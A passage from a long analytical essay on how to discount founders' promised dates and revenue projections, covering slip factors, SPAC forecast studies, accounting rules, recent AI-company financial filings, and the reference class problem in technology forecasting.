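An experiment by Buehler and colleagues gives some support for this. It followed 62 students with coursework deadlines set by someone else. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 81 percent met the deadline, but only 39 percent finished by the time they had predicted. Deadlines and finishing times had a correlation of 0.82. People finish close to the deadline, so an earlier one probably means an earlier finish, although the correlation may also partly reflect teachers giving more time for bigger assignments.

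But the deadlines that worked came from a teacher who could mark the work down, and the students' own predictions had much less effect. A founder's date is both her own prediction and her staff's deadline, and it presumably motivates them only as long as they expect consequences for missing it. An engineer who has seen six such dates missed has good reason to plan as though the seventh will be too.

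Musk's companies provide evidence on both sides. SpaceX missed its own schedule but still landed boosters about ten years before any rival, as the defence of aggressive dates would predict. It also had plenty of money, talented engineers and an unusual willingness to blow up prototypes, so the dates may explain little of its lead. Tesla has set equally aggressive dates for self-driving cars, but Ehsan describes it as still trailing Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which operates commercially in eight states.

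Even if setting an ambitious date makes people work faster, and the founder deserves admiration for that, it gives others no reason to believe the date. She expects, or should expect, to miss it. A hospital that hires staff to work with a company's robots next spring doesn't benefit from the company's extra speed if the robots still arrive late.

### Correcting the date

The simplest correction is to multiply the promised time by the person's own slip factor. Musk said at the December meeting that a useful version of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, should be in large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). That is about 13 months away, and multiplying by his slip factor of 3.2 gives about 41 months, or the spring of 2030.

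A single corrected date still looks more precise than it is. Half of the eight factors in the table lie between 2 and 5.5, which gives a range for Optimus from early 2029 to late 2032. The late end should be later, since the unfinished projects' factors are still rising. The range also leaves out the chance that Optimus never arrives.

Most founders have made too few dated claims to give a reliable slip factor, so the factor should be shrunk toward the typical figure for comparable projects, just as success rates are. Suppose the payments founder promised her first product in one year and took three, a slip factor of 3, while comparable projects typically have a factor of 2. Suppose the forecaster gives that typical figure the weight of two imaginary projects. Because slip factors multiply, the right average is the cube root of 2 × 2 × 3, or about 2.3. Her promise of twelve months then becomes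 a forecast of about 27 months.

The earlier illustration assumed that a fifth of the robots that ship do so by the promised date. If slip factors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, with a typical factor of 2, their spread follows from that assumption. If her robot ships, it then has about a two-thirds chance of taking between one year and a little over five, and about a 16 percent chance of arriving on time, a little below the average founder's 20 percent.

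Her success in payments had raised the chance that the robot ships at all from 50 to about 58 percent. Multiplying that by the 16 percent chance that it ships on time if it ships gives about 9 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent for a founder about whom the forecaster knows nothing. Her history of missed dates cancelled out the gain from her earlier success. A founder with the same payments company and a history of launching on time would come out well above 10 percent, so her dates would deserve some trust.

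A slip factor should come from claims made at a similar stage. Musk's date for Falcon Heavy was off by years when the rocket was a set of drawings, but accurate to within days once it was on the launch pad. Multiplying the remaining time by 3.4 at that point would have made no sense. The length of the promise matters less than the amount of work left, since the worst estimate in the table was for only six months.

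The other useful check is whether the promised date keeps slipping. A forecaster can divide how far the date has moved by the time that has passed. A result of 0 means the date has held, and a result of 1 means the founder expects the finish to be as far away as it was at the start. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in December 2026 he expected driverless cars everywhere by the end of 2027. The date moved ten years in eleven, a result of about 0.9.

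The same thing can happen over much shorter periods. 刘 notes that in January 2026 Musk said he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's driver-supervised software that February. In December he hoped to get both approvals that month. Nine EU countries had approved the software by the autumn, according to Ehsan, but the date Musk gave for approval in Europe and China had slipped by ten months in a little over ten months.

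Repeated delays are a reason to ignore a project's next target date, but they are much weaker evidence that the project will fail. In August 2022 Musk said he was trying to get Starship into orbit by the end of that year. In the 35 months since his 2019 speech, the target had slipped by 33 months, about as bad as the record for self-driving cars. A forecaster would have been right to treat the next date as worthless, but one who concluded that Starship would never reach orbit would have been wrong four years later.

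## Company projections compared with audited results

Few founders make enough dated claims for anyone to judge their forecasting, but nearly all give investors revenue projections. If the company later goes public, it has to publish audited accounts, and anyone who kept the projections can compare them with the results. Suppose the payments founder told investors in 2019 to expect revenue of $200 million in 2021, and the accounts for that year show $150 million. Her projection was a third too high, which is hard to dispute. Making the same comparison for every year would give her a forecasting record.

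### What an accountant vouches for

An audit is an independent accountant's check of a company's accounts for a period that has ended. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are "presented fairly in all material respects". This helps investors, who know less about the company than its managers do. The auditor of the payments company's 2025 accounts gives no opinion on what it will earn in 2027.

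Companies can also pay an accountant to examine a forecast, but the accountant vouches for much less than in an audit of results. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets the rules in *AT Section 301*. The accountant gives an opinion on whether the forecast follows the profession's presentation guidelines and whether its assumptions provide a reasonable basis for it. The accountant also warns in the report that actual results will usually differ from the forecast, and that "those differences may be material".

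One example in the standard is a forecast that assumes federal defence contracts will continue at their current level, although they are about to expire and nobody is negotiating new ones. The accountant should reject it. If renewal had looked likely, the accountant could have approved the forecast, but it would still have been wrong if the government had picked another supplier.

Accountants also distinguish a forecast from a projection. A forecast is what management expects to happen. A projection is what management expects on some hypothetical assumption, and the accountant checks only whether the figures follow reasonably from it. The robot company could therefore get a clean report on revenue "assuming that the robot ships in twelve months" without anyone having assessed the twelve months. For this reason the standard treats projections as unsuitable for the general public and limits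 them mainly to people who are negotiating with the company and can ask questions. (Outside accountancy, most people use the two words interchangeably.)

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, doesn't vouch for a company's figures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI company filed before selling shares to the public, carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and claiming otherwise is a crime.

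### Where the legal protection stops

In 1995 Congress gave public companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, because lawsuits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. As Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023) explain in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, a company that attaches suitable warnings to its forecast is not liable if the forecast fails, unless it knowingly told a falsehood. The rule protects honestly optimistic forecasts, and probably some dishonest ones, because it is hard to prove what a manager believed.

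The safe harbour does not cover an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. American companies therefore usually leave forecasts out of the prospectus and focus on what they can already show. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) warns that detailed long-range forecasts can create a substantial risk of lawsuits. The public often learns a founder's projections only when somebody leaks what she told private investors. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of other rules that restrict what a company may say while it is going public, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

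For years, private companies could get around the IPO exclusion by merging with a blank-cheque company, or SPAC, which raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private company to take public through a merger. Companies that listed this way assumed that the safe harbour covered them because they were not holding an IPO of their own. An SEC official publicly doubted this in 2021, and rules the SEC adopted in January 2024 removed the protection. By then, hundreds of young companies had published forecasts covering several years, which are the best available evidence on how well such companies predict their own revenue.

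### Forecasts by companies that merged with blank-cheque companies

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) covers two decades of SPAC mergers. Four-fifths of the companies gave at least one financial projection, and the projections extended nearly four years ahead on average. Companies met only 35 percent of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and they did worse on longer-range ones.

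Many forecasts were too recent to check, so the researchers also compared projected growth with what similar companies had achieved. The blank-cheque companies projected average revenue growth of 116 percent a year, while companies that had recently held ordinary IPOs had achieved 41 percent. To meet the average five-year projection, a company would have had to grow faster than 97 percent of those IPO companies. An investor could have used this outside view of revenue on the day of the announcement.

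Dambra and colleagues started with 480 deals announced between January 2010 and June 2022. For 231 companies, they could compare the revenue forecast for the first full year after the merger with actual revenue. The median forecast was 5 percent too high, which is not bad for a young company, but the average was 119 percent too high because some companies fell far short of their forecasts. A quarter of the forecasts were at least 35 percent too high, and another quarter were at least 5 percent too low.

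The companies that projected the fastest growth missed their projections by the widest margins. The table divides the companies that completed a merger into four equal groups.

| | Slowest projected growth | Second group | Third group | Fastest projected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue in the year before the merger | $670 million | $330 million | $161 million | $5 million |
| Average first-year forecast, compared with actual revenue | 26% too high | 25% too high | 44% too high | 387% too high |
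| Average share return over a year, compared with similar companies | −19% | −53% | −55% | −61% |
| Faced a class action alleging false or misleading statements | 9% | 8% | 21% | 28% |

The companies in the last column also had almost no revenue when they made their forecasts, so bold forecasting may not explain their poor results. When Dambra and colleagues adjusted for the previous year's revenue, projected growth no longer predicted the size of the miss. They warn that the two kinds of company are too different for a clean comparison. Three-quarters of the deals also date from 2020 and 2021, so one bad period for young companies may explain part of the shortfall.

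The payments founder's revenue forecasts at her old company may have been excellent, because by then it had customers and a history to extrapolate from. That record may be a poor guide to her forecasts for the robot company, which has no sales. Companies without sales have missed their projections by the widest margins.

### Incentives before and after a listing

The sponsor who sets up a blank-cheque company usually receives a fifth of its shares and has 18 to 24 months to complete a merger. If no merger happens, investors get their money back and the sponsor's shares are worth nothing. Dambra and colleagues cite research that found sponsors gained $51 million on average, and sponsors could profit even when the shares fell after the merger. Sponsors therefore have good reason to accept a hopeful forecast from the target company, whose managers want a high price.

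Shares of the companies projecting the fastest growth rose by an average of 7.8 percent in the five days around an announcement, compared with 1.4 percent for those projecting the slowest. Small investors bought more when the projections were more aggressive, but Dambra and colleagues found no reliable sign that large investors did.

Managers of companies that are already public have different incentives. They issue guidance, usually an estimate for the coming quarter or year, and report the result to the same investors a few months later, so they have a reason to choose a figure they can beat. Blankespoor and colleagues note that public companies rarely tell outsiders what they expect more than a year or two ahead, even though the safe harbour covers them.

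The most useful comparison is between the same companies before and after their mergers. When they needed investors to approve the deal, they projected nearly four years ahead. In the following year, only 38 percent gave any guidance, and that guidance extended about seven months ahead on average, much like that of other newly listed companies. They projected less because they no longer had a vote to win, not because they had become more modest about the future.

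Many countries allow forecasts in ordinary IPOs as well as in blank-cheque mergers. Blankespoor and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies from 11 countries, most of which found that forecasts in ordinary IPOs were too optimistic. In blank-cheque mergers, experience seems to help a little, since companies that merged with first-time sponsors missed their forecasts by larger percentages than those with repeat sponsors. Repeat sponsors may be better judges, or may need investors to come back.

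### OpenAI's $50 billion and $70 billion

A projection can be scored only against a result that measures the same thing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, provided an example in October 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reports that investors and reporters had understood the company's annualised revenue to be $70 billion, but OpenAI then told investors it was about $50 billion. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so the $70 billion figure was based on September, not an amount OpenAI had earned in any year.

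Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the $20 billion difference comes from how sales through cloud providers are recorded, not from lost business. Cloud providers rent out computing power and resell AI models to their own customers. Suppose a customer pays a provider $100 to use an AI model and the provider keeps $20, a figure chosen only for illustration. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own $80. Both end up with $80, and both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

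OpenAI converted its figure to Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies, and the converted figure became the widely quoted one. If OpenAI had projected $50 billion using its own method and someone had compared that projection with the converted $70 billion, OpenAI would have seemed to beat it by 40 percent without selling anything more.

Annualised revenue can differ widely from revenue for the year, even when the accounting is the same. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the year was only $4.6 billion because monthly revenue grew so quickly. A founder's projection of "$9 billion in 2025" would have been correct if it meant annualised revenue at the end of the year, but nearly double the actual figure if it meant revenue for the whole year.

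OpenAI's record is harder to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI has not yet filed a prospectus. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, expects it to file in 2027. Until then, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's statements to investors and on what investors tell reporters.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, calls the loss one of the largest any company has recorded in a half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

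A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can convert the loan into shares that are worth $100 at the time. If the shares triple in value, the note is worth about $300. A company that accounts for its notes at their current value has to record the extra $200 as a loss, although it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's value rose enormously in early 2026, and so did the value of its notes. The huge loss came largely from investors becoming more optimistic about the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the notes have in effect already become shares.

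Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion in the same half of 2025. It also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash, the first positive figure for a half-year. A forecaster judging whether the founders kept their promises has to check which of these measures they promised.

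An amended filing showed that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. But according to Mowshowitz, the adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, so whether Anthropic made money in the third quarter depends on whether the adjusted figure is used.

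Revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent between the first and second quarters to 47 percent between the second and third. A forecast based on the earlier pace would have put third-quarter revenue at about $28 billion, but it was $17 billion. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that it didn't expect comparable growth, adding, "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all."

The annual figures are the most reliable in the series: $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Auditors have to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but a company may include unaudited figures for part of a year.

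### Earlier projections beside the results

Some of what Anthropic told investors before its listing has become public, so outsiders can compare it with the filings.

| What Anthropic or its chief executive projected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| A first operating profit in the same quarter | A profit of $974 million, then a loss of $567 million in the third quarter |
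| Positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028 | Operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Revenue probably above OpenAI's by December 2026 | Depends on the accounting method |

The revenue projection, which MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes from the Wall Street Journal, was about 6 percent too low. In Dambra and colleagues' sample, that would have put it in the quarter of companies whose forecasts undershot the most. But those blank-cheque companies were forecasting at least a year ahead, while Anthropic gave its figure during a funding round that closed in late May, probably when the quarter was already under way. Anthropic's cash flow projection looked further ahead. In June, when the half-year that brought in $3.9 billion was nearly over, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reported that the company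 expected to have positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028. So far that projection has been much too pessimistic, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it expected its costs to rise and its losses to continue, so the cash flow may turn negative again.

The last row is the only real prediction about a rival. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that his company's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, in an interview that Fortune (2026) later called prophetic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion. On the figures each company reports, Anthropic leads by $68 billion to $50 billion. On Anthropic's accounting method, the two were roughly level, at $68 billion to $70 billion, though the comparison isn't quite fair because OpenAI's figure covers only September and Anthropic's covers three months in which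 it was growing. Whether the prediction came true therefore depends on the accounting method.

Even so, Amodei's bold forecast was close to right. Outside estimates of the companies' revenue also differed widely, and his forecast was closer than a sceptic would have expected from the base rate of young companies overtaking the market leader.

These four projections are a selected sample, because companies show investors numbers that help them raise money and reporters publish the ones that make a story. Scoring Anthropic's projections properly would require every projection in every pitch since 2021, including any for products it later dropped. Its investors probably have most of these, but the public does not.

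Anthropic's spending commitments also imply a revenue forecast. By the time its shares began trading on 19 November, it had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value. The company must therefore believe that its revenue will be several times larger within a few years. Because a mistake would be very expensive, the commitments are better evidence of what its leaders believe than anything they say in interviews. They are weak evidence that the belief is right, since senior executives tend to be overconfident in their forecasts.

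### From revenue to technical timelines

A good revenue record is some evidence that a founder is honest with numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks a founder is equally likely to give exaggerated or sober projections. Companies in the blank-cheque study had strong reasons to exaggerate and met 35 percent of their forecasts, so that rate can stand in for founders who exaggerate. Suppose also, as a guess, that sober founders meet 60 percent. One met projection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.35, or about 1.7, and raises the chance that the founder's projections are sober from 50 to 63 percent. Anthropic's revenue and cash flow projections both proved too low, but the same surge in sales explains both, so together they should count as little more than one met projection.

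That evidence is modest, and it concerns projections made to investors who could sue. A founder who is careful in those projections may be less careful when she predicts the date of a new technology in a podcast interview, where nobody loses money directly if she is wrong.

Forecasting revenue is also a different task from forecasting when a new technology will work. The company already has customers and contracts, last month's sales are a good guide to next month's, and it can check its forecasts against results every quarter. A founder predicting when a machine will gain a new capability gets no such practice, so even a perfect run of quarterly forecasts is weak support for a date ten years away.

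Revenue can still test some technical claims. If a founder predicted in 2024 that large companies would soon spend heavily on AI systems that write software, the company's accounts would help show whether the prediction was right. Tully reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year by the time it filed, up from 950 in September 2025. These customers are paying for something they can use now. Sales are a poorer test when a company charges in advance, as Tesla has done since 2016 with its self-driving package, because those sales measure how many people believe the promise.

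A profitable company is also more likely to reach a distant goal eventually, since it can pay for more attempts. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when Mowshowitz added up the figures in October. Having that much money mainly raises the chance that its technology arrives at all, and has less effect on when, unless a lack of money has been delaying the work.

Ten years of accurate revenue projections would be a reason to trust the payments founder's sales forecast for the robot's second and third years on the market. Her forecast of when the first robot will ship needs a different check, such as comparing her engineers' past schedules with their actual finish dates, neither of which appears in audited accounts.

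The two kinds of forecast are hardest to separate at the AI companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not do so. Its past revenue came from models that customers could already use, but its future revenue depends partly on a technical step that nobody has completed. An investor who accepts a revenue projection for 2030 also accepts a date for that step, and Anthropic's audited accounts cannot show whether that date is realistic.

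## Choosing the reference class for a new technology

A forecaster judging a date for an untried technical step has to look at how comparable promises turned out, and the result depends heavily on which promises count as comparable. The payments founder's robot is a hardware start-up's first product, a consumer robot, a project by someone who has succeeded in another industry, and the subject of a bold claim with a date attached. Each of these groups has its own base rate.

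### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with made-up statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, since few English people have tuberculosis. But for John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, they support opposite conclusions about whether to go.

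Collecting more cases of either kind won't answer the question, because both figures are already correct. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics, which here would be English people with tuberculosis. But Smith is also 50 and a smoker, and each added detail leaves fewer cases. In the founder's case, the class of household robots made by people who used to run payments companies is probably empty.

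Hájek (2007) argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* that the reference class problem arises under every major account of probability, not just those that define it as a frequency. A forecaster who describes a 10 percent estimate about a new robot as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the robot the estimate should depend on.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for one individual. If two models give different predictions for thousands of borrowers, a bank can wait and see which model was more accurate, but a forecaster can't compare models this way using one robot.

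In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim shows how quickly the possible reference classes multiply. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or his family, since his father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. Dictators seem more relevant, and dictators of small nuclear powers more relevant still, but Kim is the only member of that last class.

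Manheim explains that people choose a reference class using a model of what matters, whether or not they notice. Demographers think of age and sex, and political scientists think of coups. A reader of the post described two forecasters who disagreed about whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive at the start of 2021. One began with the death rate for 58-year-old American women, which gave a 0.3 percent chance that she would die, and thought 10 percent was implausibly high. The other thought death rates were the wrong place to start because the danger to her had little to do with natural causes. She lived, which was likely under either estimate.

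A forecaster should be able to explain why each feature that defines a reference class would change the result. Unlike a robot's colour, the founding year meets this requirement, since computer companies founded in 1983 went public far more often than those founded in 1985.

### Who counts as an exception

The founder's supporters will say that most robot companies aren't run by someone like her. Sceptics will reply that nearly everyone whose project later failed said the same about theirs. Commoncog's *The Base Rate Is A Hell of A Thing* makes the sceptical case well by pointing out that some people do remarkable work in their seventies, but nobody can know in advance that they will be one of them, so they should expect roughly what happens to most people.

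The post's opening example is less convincing. The writer Nick Maggiulli applied early to Stanford and concluded that this had doubled the odds of getting in, because Stanford accepted close to 20 percent of early applicants that year and 10.3 percent of applicants overall. But early applicants may have been stronger. If so, Maggiulli joined a group with a higher success rate without becoming any more likely to get in. A founder who hires a famous robotics adviser because successful companies have one could make the same mistake.

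Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the other side in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a supplement to the book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He imagines a conversation set in 2010, when he was starting a Harry Potter fan novel. A sceptic named Pat Modesto hears how successful the novel might become and puts the chance at 0.1 percent, which Pat considers generous. Yudkowsky's younger self says 10 percent. By 2014 the novel was the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its site.

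The younger Yudkowsky says he is already "walking outside" whatever reference class Pat will choose. He means that he can learn little about his own results from those of its members, not that he is better than they are. He suspects that people use the outside view to express disbelief, and that they can dismiss any project this way by picking a class that predicts failure.

He is right that this happens. A sceptic can compare the robot with flying cars as easily as an admirer can compare it with the iPhone, and neither will persuade the other. But the novel's success is weak evidence about who should get an exemption from base rates. He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, after the book had succeeded, and authors whose fan novels found no readers seldom write dialogues about them. The outcome was 100 times as probable on his estimate as on Pat's, but this selection makes that ratio much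 weaker evidence than it appears.

A better way to judge a claim that a founder is exceptional is to list what usually delays or kills projects in the reference class and ask whether the founder's difference removes any of those causes. A founder's fortune, for example, removes the risk of running out of money but not the technical risks.

She can also test the claim on a small scale. The blogger behind Commoncog wondered whether he had the rare temperament of a good investor, so he put the price of a new iPhone into Bitcoin and waited for a crash. When it came, within about a month, he felt terrible and gave up picking investments. The founder could promise something difficult in the next eight weeks and see whether she delivers.

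### What people mean by "outside view"

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo was so impressed by the research on superforecasters that he urged people to use the outside view far more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, he asked them to stop using the term. He still liked reference classes, but people were calling many other things the outside view as well. Some of the methods on his list would apply to the robot as follows.

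| Method | What a sceptic might say |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | "One in ten promises like this came true on time." |
| Extrapolating a trend | "At this rate of improvement, it will be ready in 2029." |
| Correcting for bias | "Founders are optimistic, so I'll double her date." |
| Deferring to a large group | "Most roboticists think it will take ten years." |
| Distrusting anything strange | "It sounds like science fiction." |
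| An unexplained prior | "That sort of thing hardly ever happens." |

All of these methods can be reasonable, but the evidence from forecasting tournaments mostly supports the first. Kokotajlo objects that people give the others credit for this evidence because they are also called "outside views." From his impression of hundreds of conversations, he guessed that only about 20 percent of the people who used the phrase were using a reference class at all. He had also heard people describe the same model of AI timelines as an outside view and as an inside view.

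He also objected to the idea that people have to rely on the outside view when something has never happened before. He thinks this is backwards, because the method works best with many past cases. For the first household robot, the lack of precedents is a reason to give any base rate less weight.

Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and recommended asking speakers what they mean. Another still found the distinction useful because it separates reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about causes. Kokotajlo thought the milder advice sensible but stood by his own advice. Either way, the sceptic should have to name the cases, because "On the outside view, she'll be late" could rest on 200 past projects or on a feeling.

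### Using several classes at once

Since no reference class is clearly right, Manheim recommends consulting several. In his AI example, he guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would compare AI with other technologies that people expected to change everything but that had not yet attracted much investment. Yudkowsky might compare it with a faster version of the evolution of intelligence. A forecaster who considers both will at least see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.

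Suppose a forecaster finds three reference classes for the claim that the robot will ship within twelve months. Hardware start-ups kept such promises 10 percent of the time, founders with an earlier success 20 percent, and companies promising a household robot 4 percent. (These figures are invented.) The plain average is 11 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives a little under 10 percent, so the method of averaging hardly matters here.

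The range from 4 to 20 percent matters more. A hospital deciding whether to hire staff for the robots next year doesn't need to know which reference class is best, because it should decide against hiring at any of these figures. The choice of class does matter to an investor who would get ten times her money back if the robot ships on time and nothing otherwise, because on average she would lose money at 4 percent and double it at 20.

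The classes also overlap. A company that promised a household robot is usually a hardware start-up too, so the average counts some failures twice. And the list is open-ended, as another commenter on Manheim's post noted, so the classes that come to mind are a biased sample of those a forecaster could have used.

Manheim thinks weighted averages are better than nothing, but that understanding what drives the result is better. He says that when superforecasters had to predict share prices, some built models from historical data, while he scored far better by using the probabilities implied by the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price. He admits that nothing works nearly as well for predicting the lifespans of dictators. One reader complained that the post never explained how to choose between reference classes. Manheim replied with more examples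 but no general rule.

### The hype cycle

People discussing new technology often use a reference class without realising it when they say where something is on the hype cycle. The research firm Gartner first published this curve in 1995. On it, expectations shoot up after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and climb gradually to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve every year and says it shows how a technology "will evolve over time".

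If technologies followed the curve, a founder whose robot had disappointed everybody could use it to forecast a recovery.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies. They tested three of them, tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal, against counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended using a mathematical model for the curve, so that the placements could be based on measurements. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, but they used the same 46 technologies and the same three test cases. The two studies therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence, from a single industry.

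The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner emerging technology chart from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. People think it does because they remember the technologies that recovered. Technologies on the first chart, from 1995, fared differently from one another. According to Mullany's article, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), object-oriented programming is now everywhere, emergent computing has vanished from public view, and speech recognition took decades longer to mature than expected.

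The Economist extended Mullany's work in its 2024 article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten don't come back. If both figures are about right, about half of breakthrough technologies enter the trough, since the 40 percent that recover make up a fifth of the total. The rest either fade without a dramatic collapse or become popular without one, as cloud computing and social media did.

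On this evidence, a disappointed founder who points to the curve has about a 40 percent chance of being right. That figure depends on Gartner's judgement about which technologies were hyped and the magazine's about which recovered. The curve also has no fixed time scale, so even a forecaster who is confident that a technology will recover doesn't know whether it will take three years or thirty.

The article shows how little a rate like this can settle. It suggested that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle, but Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 44 times its revenue for all of 2024. A rate of six in ten never justified confidence that AI would fade, and the class combined technologies that had fast-growing sales with ones that had hardly any customers.

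### How past technology forecasts turned out

Another popular class consists of earlier predictions about technology. The results range from very good to terrible.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, had experts score predictions from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. The predictions were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as weapons and armour. A household robot needs both kinds of technology, and by this standard forecasts about its software deserve more trust than forecasts about its hands.

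At the other extreme, the programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of well-known futurists in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). Ray Kurzweil, probably the best known of them, was right less than 10 percent of the time, though he had rated his own predictions for 2009 as 86 percent correct. The two scores do not cover exactly the same predictions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that such scores depend heavily on who assigns them.

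*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is more useful for judging dates. It tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, but expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened.

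The forecasts studied also put events too late about as often as too early, whereas founders are nearly always too early. The most likely reason for the difference is that most of these forecasters were predicting other people's work.

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, doubted that anyone could learn much from such records. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he noted that old forecasts are often too vague to score and rarely include a probability. There is also usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard they were to get right. A forecaster who said in 1995 that computers would be faster by 2020 was right, and so was one who said that most people would carry a computer in their pocket, but only the second deserves much credit.

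These objections rule out quoting one hit rate for "technology forecasts". The findings about method and distance are safer, because vague wording and missing probabilities could produce them only by affecting some groups of forecasts much more than others.

### Frequencies and trends

Most of the base rates discussed so far have been frequencies, such as how often bold claims come true. A forecaster can also use a trend, by measuring how fast some quantity has been improving and estimating when it will reach the promised level. One commenter on Manheim's post compared the difference to calculus. A base rate assumes things will stay at their usual level, while a trend line assumes they will keep changing at their usual speed.

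Forecasts based on a past range and on a recent trend can differ widely. When Manheim wrote in August 2020, Tesla's share price was $1,800, and for 90 percent of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000. Relying on that range would have meant forecasting a crash. But the price had also risen about ninefold in a year, or threefold every six months. Extending that trend would have meant forecasting $5,400 by February. The price that month was about $3,900, after adjusting for a share split, so both forecasts were wrong, although the trend was closer this time.

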